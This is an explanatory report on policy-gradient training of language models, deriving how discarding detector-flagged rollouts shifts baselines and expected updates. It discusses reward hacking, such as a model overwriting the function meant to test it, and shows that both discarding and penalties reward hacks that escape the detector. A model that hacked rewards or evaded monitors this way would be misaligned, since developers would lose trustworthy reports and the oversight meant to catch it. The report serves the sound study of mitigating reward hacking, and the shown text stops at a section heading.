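# How discarding flagged samples changes what policy gradient training teaches

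## Policy gradients, baselines and the ways to discard a sample

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model answers a prompt several times, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and a weight update makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Developers use this method after pretraining to improve mathematics, coding and tool use, or to bring the model's manner closer to what people prefer. Many pipelines add a step between scoring and the update, in which a detector flags some of the answers and the training code leaves them out of the update. The detector can be a fixed rule, a small classifier or a second language model acting as judge. Papers call this step screening, filtering or masking, and this report uses "discarding" for all three.

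In reinforcement learning, discarding an answer can change what the remaining answers teach. The update compares each answer's reward with a baseline, often the average reward of the answers sampled with it, so removing one answer can shift the baseline for the others. The updated model also generates the next batch, so the removal can affect later training data too. A supervised dataset is fixed, so deleting a bad example changes little about what the model learns from the rest.

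### The policy gradient

The model in training is the policy, written π. For a given prompt it assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y, and one sampled response is a rollout. Training tries to raise the expected reward

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all responses. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(y) R(y). Nobody can compute that sum directly, because there are far too many responses. The identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y) turns it into an average, which sampling can estimate:

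∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ].

This is the policy gradient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the same form for trajectories of many steps. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the code can compute it from the model's outputs alone. The factor ∇log π(y), called the score function, is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely, and the reward sets how far the update moves along it.

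If every reward is positive, each update makes every sampled response more likely, some more than others, and the gradient estimate is noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from each reward R. The difference, R − b, is called the advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the score function, ∇log π(y), has mean zero. The probabilities always sum to one, so Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0. For example, suppose a policy writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and its only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of A. The score is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, so the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and it remains zero when both scores are multiplied by the same constant. If every B is discarded,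 only A responses remain, each with a score of 0.2. The average score is then 0.2, so the constant no longer cancels.

*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for using extra information in the baseline: the information must be independent of the token under evaluation, given the text before it. A reference solution meets this condition. The response's own reward does not, and neither does feedback that a verifier produced by reading the response, such as a detector's verdict on a rollout.

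### Group means, leave-one-out and critics

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. It computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting this mean from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Without the division, they would be +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

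Each rollout's own reward is included in the mean subtracted from it, which slightly violates the independence condition. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by averaging only the other rollouts. For a successful rollout in the example, the others earned 0, 0 and 1, so the baseline is 1/3 and the advantage is +2/3; for a failed one, the baseline is 2/3 and the advantage is −2/3. These are 4/3 times the GRPO values before division by the standard deviation. In general, with K rollouts, the mean-centred advantage equals (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out advantage. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove this in an appendix to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* and point out that the learning rate can absorb the constant. Including a rollout's own reward in the mean is therefore harmless as long as K is the same for every prompt.

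Dividing by the standard deviation gives disproportionately large gradients to groups with little variance, meaning very easy or very hard prompts, as Feng and colleagues note. One success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of about 3.9, against 1 for a success in an evenly split group. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no policy gradient. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these "zero-variance prompts".

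Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, gets its baseline from a critic instead of a group. The critic is a second network that learns to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far, so it can give each token its own advantage. A badly fitted critic makes the gradient noisier but, according to Venkatraman and colleagues, does not bias it if the advantage uses the full observed reward; variants that rely on the critic's predictions partway through a response do introduce bias.

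PPO also contributed a brake that GRPO took over. Pipelines often make several updates from one batch, so by the later updates the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the rollouts. The importance ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the one that generated it. The objective for each token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

with ε often 0.2. Take a token with ρ = 1.3. If its advantage is +1, it contributes a flat 1.2, and a flat term has no gradient: the token has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. If its advantage is −1, it contributes −1.3 and its gradient survives. So even ordinary PPO drops some samples from some updates, by a rule that looks at the advantage's sign as well as the ratio.

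Finally, most GRPO losses include a KL term, which penalizes divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. This term pulls the policy back towards the reference model regardless of reward.

### Who flags samples, and why

The best-known reason to use a detector is to catch reward hacking, in which a response earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where a response can overwrite the function meant to test it. They use two kinds of detector, a probe (a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activations) and a larger language model that scores each response from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking. Both kinds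 miss some hacks and flag some responses that aren't hacks, so the flagged responses are not exactly the hacked ones.

Some developers also discard responses that hit the token limit. These responses usually haven't reached an answer, so they get no reward even if the reasoning was going well, and the developers prefer to leave them out rather than treat them as wrong.

Some methods discard uniform groups, in which every sample receives the same reward, for efficiency, because every advantage in them is zero. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes how DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups after generating them. Identifying them requires only comparing rewards, not examining the text.

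When a token's probability has changed a lot since generation, its importance ratio can be extreme enough to dominate a batch. Some pipelines mask such tokens, or the whole rollout, to keep training numerically stable. Truncated importance sampling is a milder treatment that caps the ratio and keeps the sample.

### Five choices inside one word

"We drop flagged rollouts" is too vague to specify an algorithm. The pseudocode below shows a GRPO-style update on fresh rollouts, with the clip omitted for brevity. Each comment in capitals marks a decision the programmer has to make.

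```
for each prompt:
    y[1..K] = rollouts sampled from the policy
    r[i]    = reward(y[i])
    flag[i] = detector(y[i])

    m = mean(r)           # MEAN: over all K, or kept only?
    s = std(r)            # SPREAD: over all K, or kept only?
    A[i] = (r[i] - m) / (s + small constant)

    policy_loss[i] = -A[i] * logprob(y[i])
    kl_loss[i]     = beta * kl_to_reference(y[i])

    if flag[i]:
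        policy_loss[i] = 0    # POLICY LOSS: zero it
        kl_loss[i] = 0        # KL: or leave it in?

loss = sum(policy_loss + kl_loss) / n
                          # COUNT: n = all rollouts, or kept only?
```

Two recent papers differ on these questions. Wong and colleagues call their version screening. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, send the gradient from flagged rollouts into a removable set of extra weights. This discards those rollouts for the trained weights that stay in the final model.

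| Choice | Wong and colleagues | Ward and colleagues (weights that stay) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy loss of a flagged rollout | zero | zero |
| Group mean | kept rollouts | kept rollouts |
| Standard deviation | kept rollouts | all rollouts |
| KL term of a flagged rollout | stays in | dropped |
| Divisor | not specified | original count |

The choice of mean has the largest consequences. If a detector flags the fourth rollout as a hack in the earlier example with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the whole-group baseline of 0.5 gives the three kept rollouts advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which sum to −0.5. Flagged hacks tend to earn high reward, so the kept advantages typically have a negative sum, and Ward and colleagues found that this made the model they meant to keep less stable. With the kept-only baseline of 1/3, the advantages are +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which sum to zero. Ward and colleagues justify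 the switch on the grounds that baselines cancel, though only approximately with finite groups. But baselines cancel only when every response is included in the average, as the example with A and B showed. For weights that learn only from kept rollouts, changing the baseline also changes the expected update.

The choice of standard deviation matters less here. Dividing by the standard deviation of the kept rewards (0.47) gives the honest success an advantage of +1.41, and dividing by that of all four rewards (0.5) gives it +1.33.

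Kept-only statistics have another drawback when the detector flags both successes. The kept rewards are then both 0, so the kept-only advantages are also 0 and the group contributes no gradient, whereas the whole-group baseline would still make both failures less likely. Wong and colleagues sample sixteen rollouts for each of sixteen prompts per step, and they report that heavy screening produces many groups with no gradient, which shrinks the effective batch.

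They keep the KL term on flagged rollouts so that the total KL loss stays comparable with runs that do no screening. Flagged rollouts therefore still have some influence on training. Where the reference model seldom hacks, the KL term weakly discourages hacking, though the effect is very small in their runs, which use a coefficient of 0.001. In the larger of Ward and colleagues' two reinforcement learning set-ups, the coefficient is zero, so the term has no effect.

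If half of 256 rollouts are flagged and discarded, dividing the summed gradient by 256 gives a result half as long as dividing by the 128 that were kept. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which removes much of a steady difference but not the effect of a sudden jump in the flag rate. If each group is instead divided by its own kept count, the only sample kept from a heavily flagged group weighs as much as a whole group elsewhere.

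### Discarding against a penalty

A penalty uses the same detector but lowers the flagged rollout's reward before the group statistics are computed, and changes nothing after that. Wong and colleagues test a thresholded penalty, which deducts a fixed amount whenever the detector's score passes a cut-off, and a progressive penalty, which grows with the score. Their standard deduction equals the full reward for a correct solution, so a detected hack gets the same reward as a failed attempt. The table shows the advantages in the running example, before any division by the standard deviation.

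| Treatment of rollout 4 | Baseline | Rollout 1 (solved) | Rollouts 2 and 3 (failed) | Rollout 4 (flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Discarded, whole-group baseline | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | no update |
| Discarded, kept-only baseline | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 | no update |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Penalty of 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the penalties directly lower the probability of the flagged response. They also make the reward depend on the detector's verdict, which gives the policy a direct incentive to produce hacks that the detector misses. Discarding assigns no explicit reward to a flagged response, but the update is the same as if the response had earned a reward equal to the baseline.

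### Biased relative to what

An update is unbiased for a given objective if its average over many batches equals that objective's gradient, up to a positive constant that the learning rate can absorb. Whether discarding samples biases training therefore depends on the objective, and there are three serious candidates.

- **The reward as given**, E[R], which counts a flagged response at whatever the scorer paid.
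- **The corrected reward**, which is R for unflagged responses and some low value for flagged ones.
- **The kept average**, E[R | not flagged], the mean reward among the rollouts that survive the detector.

The reward as given, the corrected reward and the kept average can move in different directions as a policy changes. Suppose a policy hacks on 40% of rollouts, solves the task honestly on 20% and fails on 40%. Hacks and honest solutions both earn a reward of 1, failures earn 0, and a detector catches every hack. The average reward as given is 0.6. The corrected reward, which scores hacks as 0, is 0.2. The kept average, which leaves hacks out, is 0.2/0.6, or one third. If hacking rises to 70%, while honest solutions fall to 10% and failures to 20%, the reward as given rises to 0.8, the corrected reward falls to 0.1 and the kept average stays at one third. The kept average doesn't depend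 on how often the policy hacks, as long as the ratio of honest solutions to failures stays the same.

The right candidate to compare against depends on what the detector is for. Someone who discards reward hacks presumably wants the corrected reward, since the given one was faulty. Someone who masks extreme importance ratios accepts the reward and wants a lower-variance estimate of the original gradient. Responses cut off at the length limit are harder to classify. Scoring them zero is right if reaching the limit counts as failing, but wrong if the limit only exists to save compute.

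## What discarding does to the expected update

The update from a single batch depends on which responses the policy sampled. Averaging over many batches removes this randomness, and the average has a simple form even when the training code discards some samples. The derivation below assumes a single prompt, fresh rollouts, no KL term, and a constant baseline. An extremely large group gives a nearly constant baseline, but small groups and learned critics introduce additional errors.

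### The implied reward of a discarded rollout

Let M be 1 for a flagged rollout and 0 for any other, R its reward and b the baseline. Multiplying by (1 − M) deletes the flagged rollouts, so the average update is

E[ (1 − M)(R − b) ∇log π ].

Written out, this is a sum over all possible responses of π(y)(1 − M)(R − b) ∇log π(y). Since π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y), it equals

Σ (1 − M)(R − b) ∇π(y).

For any given response the reward, the flag and the baseline are plain numbers that don't change as the weights move. The gradient can therefore come outside the sum:

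∇E[ (1 − M)(R − b) ] = ∇E[ (1 − M)R ] − b ∇E[ 1 − M ].

The average of 1 − M is one minus the flag rate, so its gradient is the gradient of the flag rate with the sign reversed. The two minus signs cancel, which leaves

∇E[ (1 − M)R ] + b ∇E[M] = ∇E[ (1 − M)R + M·b ].

The expression in the last bracket is a reward function that assigns an unflagged response its ordinary reward R and a flagged response the baseline b. On average, then, discarding flagged rollouts has the same effect as keeping them and giving each one a reward of b. A rollout with that reward has an advantage of b − b = 0, so it contributes nothing to the update.

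The derivation still applies if the detector is a probe on the policy's own activations. The probe's outputs shift as the weights change, but the training code and the derivation both treat each output as a fixed label. The derivation also applies if the detector is random, with M as the probability of a flag.

Without a baseline (b = 0), discarding flagged responses would be equivalent to giving them a reward of 0, which is the corrected reward if you consider a hack worth nothing. Discarding is therefore lenient only because of the baseline, whose terms no longer cancel once flagged responses are missing from the average.

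*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) trains a single model both to solve visual problems with tools and to inspect its own answers. An appendix explains, under the heading "Masking Is Not a Baseline", that updating only the tokens of whichever role made the mistake would change the expected update, because the mask depends on what the policy wrote. The update loses the average of advantage times score over the removed tokens, which is zero only if those tokens are uncorrelated with the advantage. When the developers trained such a variant, training reward dropped substantially and the model made fewer tool calls. The variant also changes how much text each update learns from, so the comparison can't measure the size of the bias.

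Research on recommender systems has a closer precedent. A company may want to train a new policy on logs of what its old system showed people. The standard correction weights each logged choice by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that this estimate in effect assigns a reward of 0 to choices the old system never made, since those have no log entries to weight. They also shifted every reward in an image-classification task from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0. This doesn't change which policy is best, but the learned policies became much worse because the 0 assigned to unlogged choices was now the highest possible reward instead of the lowest.

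Subtracting a baseline b shifts rewards in the same way. A missing rollout earns 0 on the shifted scale, which is b on the original scale. Sachdeva and colleagues connect their reward shift to the baselines of policy gradient methods. Their problem is harder in one respect, since nobody knows what the unlogged choices would have earned. A developer who discards a flagged rollout has the rollout and could give it any reward.

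### A kept-only baseline optimizes the kept average

Write f for the flag rate, q = 1 − f for the share of rollouts kept, and k for the kept average:

k = E[ (1 − M)R ] / q.

The quotient rule gives its gradient:

∇k = (1/q) ( ∇E[ (1 − M)R ] − k ∇q ).

With a kept-only baseline, b = k, the earlier derivation gives an expected update of ∇E[(1 − M)R] − k∇q = q∇k. This is the gradient of k, the average reward among kept rollouts, multiplied by q, the share of rollouts kept.

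For any other baseline the same algebra leaves a second term:

expected update = q ∇k + (b − k) ∇f.

The first term improves the kept responses, and the second changes the flag rate directly. The second term pushes the policy towards flagged responses when the baseline b is above the kept average, and away from them when b is below it. The other candidate objectives give updates of the same form. If a flagged response has a true value of v, the correct update has v where discarding has b, so discarding adds an error of (b − v) ∇f. With rewards of 0 and 1 and hacks worth 0, this error favours hacks unless every reward in the baseline is 0.

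For a single prompt, the factor q is a constant. Across prompts it differs, so a prompt with half its rollouts flagged counts half as much as one with none flagged. Dividing each group's sum by its kept count instead of its full size cancels q, and in a large group every prompt then counts equally. The choice of divisor therefore changes the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how for updates that keep only correct answers. Dividing by the number of samples gives the gradient of the success probability, while dividing by the number of successes gives approximately the gradient of its logarithm, which puts far more weight on hard prompts.

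The paper's central theorem states that the average score among successful samples equals the gradient of the log of the success probability. The theorem holds for any fixed selection rule, so the average score among kept rollouts is ∇log q. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the leftover average score of 0.2 is the derivative of log q at q = 0.8 with respect to the log-odds of A. A baseline multiplies this leftover score, so its value affects the expected update once samples are missing. To reduce variance without changing the expected update, the paper's method subtracts the average score of all samples, including the failures that its main term ignores.

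Methods that train on a tail of the reward distribution are also constrained in their choice of baseline. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) searches for mathematical formulas and updates only on the best few per cent of each batch. It notes that, in theory, the baseline for this update must be the reward at the cutoff, whereas an ordinary policy gradient leaves the choice to the user. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) covers the opposite case, where a cautious learner trains on its worst outcomes, and gives an example in which omitting the cutoff baseline makes the gradient error arbitrarily large. The cutoff is the correct baseline in both methods because they keep a fixed share of samples and the cutoff varies. A detector instead applies a fixed rule, so the share of samples kept varies and the corresponding baseline is the average reward of the kept samples.

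The kept average is a sensible goal if the detector also runs after deployment and the system resamples until a response passes. Users then see only kept responses, and extra attempts only add compute. Sachdeva and colleagues test a similar remedy, which sets the probability of every unlogged choice to zero and rescales the rest. It removes the bias, but the old system has to run alongside the new one permanently, and the policies performed poorly, perhaps because the restriction often ruled out the best choice.

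Masking actions before sampling differs from discarding samples afterward. A game-playing agent can give illegal moves zero probability before it picks one. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) cites an earlier proof that this keeps the policy gradient unbiased. That agent acts with the masked policy, whereas a language model whose flagged rollouts were deleted from the loss can still generate such rollouts.

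### When the flagged rollouts are hacks

Suppose a policy solves a problem correctly with probability 0.2, fails with probability 0.5 and hacks with probability 0.3. Correct answers and hacks get a reward of 1, failures get 0, and the detector flags every hack and nothing else.

An update rule turns these rewards into changes in probability. The simplest is the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than how far it moves the weights. For a policy stored as a table with a separate entry for every response, each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one (*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2024). *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) starts from the same rule. For small steps,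 a response gains probability if its reward is above the policy's average and loses probability if it is below.

The policy's average reward must count discarded responses at their implied reward. With a whole-group baseline, the hack's implied reward is 0.5, so the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the hack's implied reward is 0.15 above that. The table gives the same calculation for each treatment. Its last column shows the hack rate if small steps continue, with the baseline recomputed each time, until no failures remain.

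| Treatment of hacks | Hack's reward, actual or implied | Policy average | Correct, relative to average | Wrong, relative to average | Hack, relative to average | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 60% |
| Discarded, whole-group baseline | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.65 | −0.35 | +0.15 | 40% |
| Discarded, kept-only baseline | 0.29 | 0.29 | +0.71 | −0.29 | 0 | 30% |
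| Penalized to a reward of 0 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0% |
| Penalized to a reward of −1 | −1 | −0.10 | +1.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0% |

With a whole-group baseline, training still pushes the policy towards the hack, even though no hack ever enters the update. Among the kept rollouts, correct answers have an advantage of +0.5 and make up 20% of all samples, while failures have an advantage of −0.5 and make up 50%, so the weighted sum is −0.15. The kept responses as a whole therefore lose probability. Because probabilities must sum to one, the hack, which is the only other response, gains the probability they lose.

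Let h be the average reward the scorer gives flagged rollouts. With no intervention, the push toward a flagged response is q(h − k), the amount by which h exceeds the policy's average reward. Discarding with a whole-group baseline multiplies this push by the flag rate f, giving f × q(h − k). At a flag rate of 30%, discarding removes 70% of the push, reducing +0.5 to +0.15. If hacks are 2% of rollouts, it removes nearly all of the push, and the choice of baseline hardly matters. If hacks are 90% of rollouts, it removes only a tenth.

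Discarding with a whole-group baseline is therefore most effective early, before the policy has learned to hack. In the final column, where the hack is already common, the hack rate rises from 30% to about 40% while correct answers rise from 20% to 60%. Once the failures are gone, the whole-group mean and the implied reward of a hack are both 1, so the policy gradient does not distinguish a hack from a solution.

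A kept-only baseline holds the hack rate at its starting value and moves all the failures' probability to correct answers. This is much better than no intervention, but a policy that hacks 30% of the time before training still does so afterwards. Only the two penalties eliminate hacks. Early in training, the stronger penalty pulls the policy's average reward below zero, so failures score slightly better than average and the policy learns to fail more often in place of hacking. This stops once hacks are rare enough for the average to turn positive.

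### When the flagged rollouts are failures

The effect reverses when flagged rollouts earn little reward. Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability 0.3, answers wrongly with probability 0.3, and hits the length limit with probability 0.4. Wrong answers and rollouts cut off at the limit both earn 0.

| Treatment of cut-off rollouts | Reward, actual or implied | Policy average | Correct, relative to average | Wrong, relative to average | Cut off, relative to average |
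|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discarding | 0 | 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Discarded, whole-group baseline | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.58 | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Discarded, kept-only baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

When the discarded rollouts are the cut-off ones, a whole-group baseline pushes the policy away from them. The sign differs from the hacking example because the whole-group mean lies between the average reward of the kept rollouts and that of the flagged ones. Hacks get more reward than the average kept rollout, so including them raises the baseline above the kept average, and the kept rollouts lose probability on balance. Cut-off rollouts get less reward, which lowers the baseline below the kept average and makes the kept rollouts more likely on balance.

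With a whole-group baseline, discarding weakens the original pressure but doesn't reverse it, whatever its direction. For cut-off rollouts, −0.30 becomes −0.12, which is 40% of the original because the flag rate is 40%. The pressure weakens further as the policy improves. When only 5% of responses still hit the limit, the pressure is 5% of what it would be without discarding, so the last few long responses disappear very slowly.

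A kept-only baseline makes cut-off responses neither more nor less likely. In the table model, 40% of responses continue to be cut off, while correct answers replace the wrong ones. Every kept rollout then earns 1, so all the advantages are zero and training stops, even though two in five responses never reach an answer. Someone who logs only the accuracy of kept rollouts would see a perfect score and not notice the cut-off responses. Whether this outcome is bad depends on what those responses would have become with more room. If most were on their way to a correct answer, a reward of 0 would punish good reasoning, and the kept-only baseline avoids that. If most were making no progress, the baseline leaves that fault uncorrected.

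### Why zero doesn't guarantee a steady flag rate

In both examples, the kept-only baseline gives the flagged response a value of exactly 0. This leaves the flag rate unchanged only because the table stores every whole response separately and is updated with small natural-gradient steps. The result doesn't hold for ordinary gradient steps, even on the same table.

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that an ordinary step changes each response's logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability, in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. In the hacking example with a kept-only baseline, per unit of step size, the correct answer's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.14, the wrong answer's falls by 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.14, and the hack's does not change. But the softmax depends only on differences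 between logits. Because the wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the probability-weighted average logit falls by 0.043. The hack becomes more likely because its logit is now higher relative to that average.

Now suppose there are fifty different wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. Each of their logits falls by only 0.003, the average logit rises by 0.027, and the hack becomes less likely. The rewards, the flags and the flag rate are the same in both versions, so the direction in which the hack rate changes depends only on how many different wrong answers the failure probability is split among.

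Every response from a language model depends on the same weights, so the model isn't a table of either kind. An update that makes one response more likely will change the probability of many others, including ones that the policy didn't sample and ones that the detector removed. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* analyses a related effect in agents that choose among actions, some of which are illegal in some situations. Shared weights can steadily degrade these agents' policies in situations that training hasn't reached.

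The spillover can lower or raise the hack rate. Reinforcing honest solutions may strengthen habits that hacks don't share, which lowers the hack rate even though the policy gradient doesn't directly push it down. Or honest solutions and hacks may have a lot of text in common, such as the same careful reading of the test file, so that reinforcing one reinforces the other. The expected update is q times the gradient of the kept average in both cases, so that gradient alone doesn't determine what happens to the flag rate.

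### Shared beginnings and survivorship bias

One predictable kind of spillover comes from shared openings. A language model writes a response one token at a time and often commits to an approach in the first few sentences. Flagged and unflagged responses can share that opening and diverge much later. When an unflagged response has a positive advantage, the update reinforces all of its tokens, including any opening it shares with discarded responses.

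Suppose a policy chooses between approaches X and Y with equal probability. The detector flags X half the time, and each unflagged X sample earns a reward of 1. The detector never flags Y, which earns 0.8 on average. Suppose also that training can change how often the policy chooses X but not how often X is flagged, perhaps because that depends on details of the problem that the model can't predict.

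Out of every 100 rollouts, 25 are kept X rollouts with a total reward of 25, and 50 are Y rollouts with a total reward of 40. The average reward of the kept rollouts is 65/75, or 0.867. Each kept X rollout therefore has an advantage of +0.133, and the Y rollouts have an average advantage of −0.067. The update makes X more likely, so the flag rate starts to rise from 25%. If training continues, the policy eventually chooses X every time. Half of its rollouts are then flagged, and the average reward of the kept ones is 1.

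If flagged rollouts count as 0, X is the wrong choice, because it is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 0.8. The policy's true average has fallen from 0.65 to 0.5, whereas always choosing Y would have raised it to 0.8.

This is survivorship bias, because the update evaluates X using only the attempts that the detector did not flag. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) applies the term to models that predict what will happen on the road. These models rarely predict a collision, even when the recorded drive is moments from one and the conflict is plainly visible. In reinforcement learning the bias also compounds, because a policy that favours X will generate more X in the next batch.

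If the baseline is the average reward of the kept samples, the average push on an approach equals the share of its samples that go unflagged times the difference between the average reward of its kept samples and the baseline. The approach gains whenever that difference is positive. A higher flag rate slows the gain but can't turn it into a loss, so the policy would still drift towards X even if the detector flagged it 99% of the time.

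A whole-group baseline does somewhat better here when the flagged rollouts earn little. If flagged X rollouts earn 0, the whole-group mean starts at 0.65 and the implied average for X is halfway between 1 and 0.65, or 0.825, so X still narrowly beats Y. The mean falls as X becomes more common, and X and Y have equal implied averages when the policy chooses X two-thirds of the time, so the flag rate settles at 33%. If the flagged rollouts are hacks that earn 1, the whole-group mean is 0.9, the implied average for X is 0.95, and the bias is worse than with the kept-only baseline.

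The result in this example depends on the assumption that training can't affect how X ends. Within X, unflagged endings get a reward of 1 and flagged ones get an implied reward of 0.867, so a model that could tell them apart in advance would also learn to steer towards unflagged endings. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each choice, small natural-gradient steps make the two effects cancel exactly. The policy chooses X more often, but X ends in a flag less often, so the overall flag rate stays the same. Survivorship bias appears when the choice of approach is easier to learn than how to avoid a flag. That seems likely to be common, since choosing an approach is a single early decision, while running out of space, for example, results from thousands of small ones.

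The bias also arises only if the flags depend on the response. A rule that removes whole prompts changes the mix of prompts but not the comparison among responses to each remaining prompt. Gholipour and colleagues (2026) treat selecting prompts and selecting completed rollouts separately in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for generating training data more efficiently. They warn that choosing completed rollouts by their realized reward can bias the update, because the retained set no longer represents what the policy produces. A detector's flag isn't a reward, but the two are strongly related in all the examples here.

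### Reweighting, and what it can't recover

Inverse-probability weighting is a standard way to drop samples without biasing the update. It keeps each flagged rollout with some small probability ε and multiplies the contribution of each one it keeps by 1/ε. A flagged rollout then contributes, on average, ε × (1/ε) = 1 times its ordinary amount, so the expected update is that of the original objective. The baseline has to be the ordinary one, with flagged rollouts included, and the code has to divide by the original number of rollouts.

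*Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this to GRPO to save computation. If a rollout's absolute advantage is at or below the group's average, the method drops it with a fixed probability. It keeps all the others. Each kept rollout is weighted by the fraction of the group that was kept, divided by that rollout's own chance of being kept, because the code averages over the kept rollouts rather than the original group. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems was 2.37 times as fast as with plain GRPO, and average accuracy on six benchmarks was 3.36% higher. An unbiased estimate of the same gradient gives no reason to expect higher accuracy, so that gain presumably has another source.

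Some methods deliberately leave out the weights that would correct for discarding. If a sample is kept with probability p and not reweighted, its expected contribution shrinks to p times the full amount, and the bias is the missing fraction, 1 − p. *Learn Where Outcomes Diverge* (2026) accepts this bias when training robot policies on selected segments of each trajectory. It gives low keeping probabilities only to segments where outcomes vary little. Those segments have small gradients, so discarding most of them without reweighting adds little bias and avoids the noise that large weights would add.

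Flagged hacks have high rewards and, while failures are common, large advantages, so discarding them removes a large part of the expected update. If the kept samples are not reweighted, a hack with reward R that is kept with probability p contributes to the expected update as if its reward were b + p(R − b), where b is the baseline. This value moves from b to R as p goes from 0 to 1. The same formula applies when a detector misses a random fraction p of hacks, although the missed hacks also raise the baseline if it is computed only from kept samples.

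Weighting the surviving hacks gives the update high variance. In the hacking example, a batch of 256 rollouts contains about 77 hacks. If the code keeps each hack with probability ε = 0.01, the expected number of survivors is 0.77. Nearly half of all batches contain no surviving hacks, and their updates are the same as if the code had discarded every hack. In the other batches, each surviving hack counts as much as a hundred ordinary rollouts. The average over thousands of batches is correct, but the policy changes a good deal over that many batches, and a few extreme updates could destabilize it well before the errors average out. A larger ε reduces the variance but also removes the reason for discarding samples.

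At ε = 0 the method fails because 1/ε is undefined, which is why Zhu and colleagues require every dropping probability to be below one. No weighting of the kept rollouts can make up for the missing ones, since the kept rollouts contain no information about what the others earned. Sachdeva and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logged data, where the error is a bias, so it persists even with unlimited data and methods that reduce variance don't help. In their illustration, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy chooses actions missing from the log 60% of the time, and each of those actions earns −1, the estimate replaces their contribution of −0.6 with 0. The bad policy's estimated average is then also −0.1, so the learner can't distinguish it from the good one.

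Recovering the original objective is worthwhile only if that objective was right. Gholipour and colleagues distinguish three claims that papers on dropping samples tend to conflate: that a method follows the intended objective exactly, that it is unbiased for a modified objective, and that quality held up in the experiments. When samples are dropped to save computation or limit numerical noise, the intended objective is the reward as given, and reweighting is the principled correction. When samples are dropped because they are hacks, reweighting restores the push towards hacking that the detector was meant to remove. In the running example, perfect reweighting would bring that push from +0.15 back to +0.5.

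A developer who thinks a hack is worth 0 can instead train for that directly, with a penalty that sets the reward for flagged hacks to 0. Both the penalty and discarding favour hacks that escape the detector, though discarding does so less. In the example, an undetected hack gets a reward of 1 under every treatment. A detected hack gets 0 under the penalty, an implied 0.29 when discarded with a kept-only baseline, and an implied 0.5 when discarded with a whole-group baseline. Going undetected therefore raises the reward by 1, 0.71 or 0.5 respectively. Discarding with a whole-group baseline weakens this incentive most, but it also pushes hardest towards the hacks the detector did catch.

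## Small groups, rescaling and learned critics

The derivation so far treats the baseline as a constant. In practice, GRPO estimates it from a few rollouts, typically 4 to 16 according to *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and discarding flagged ones leaves fewer. PPO instead uses a critic, whose predictions depend on which rollouts it was trained on.

### A group of sixteen with twelve hacks

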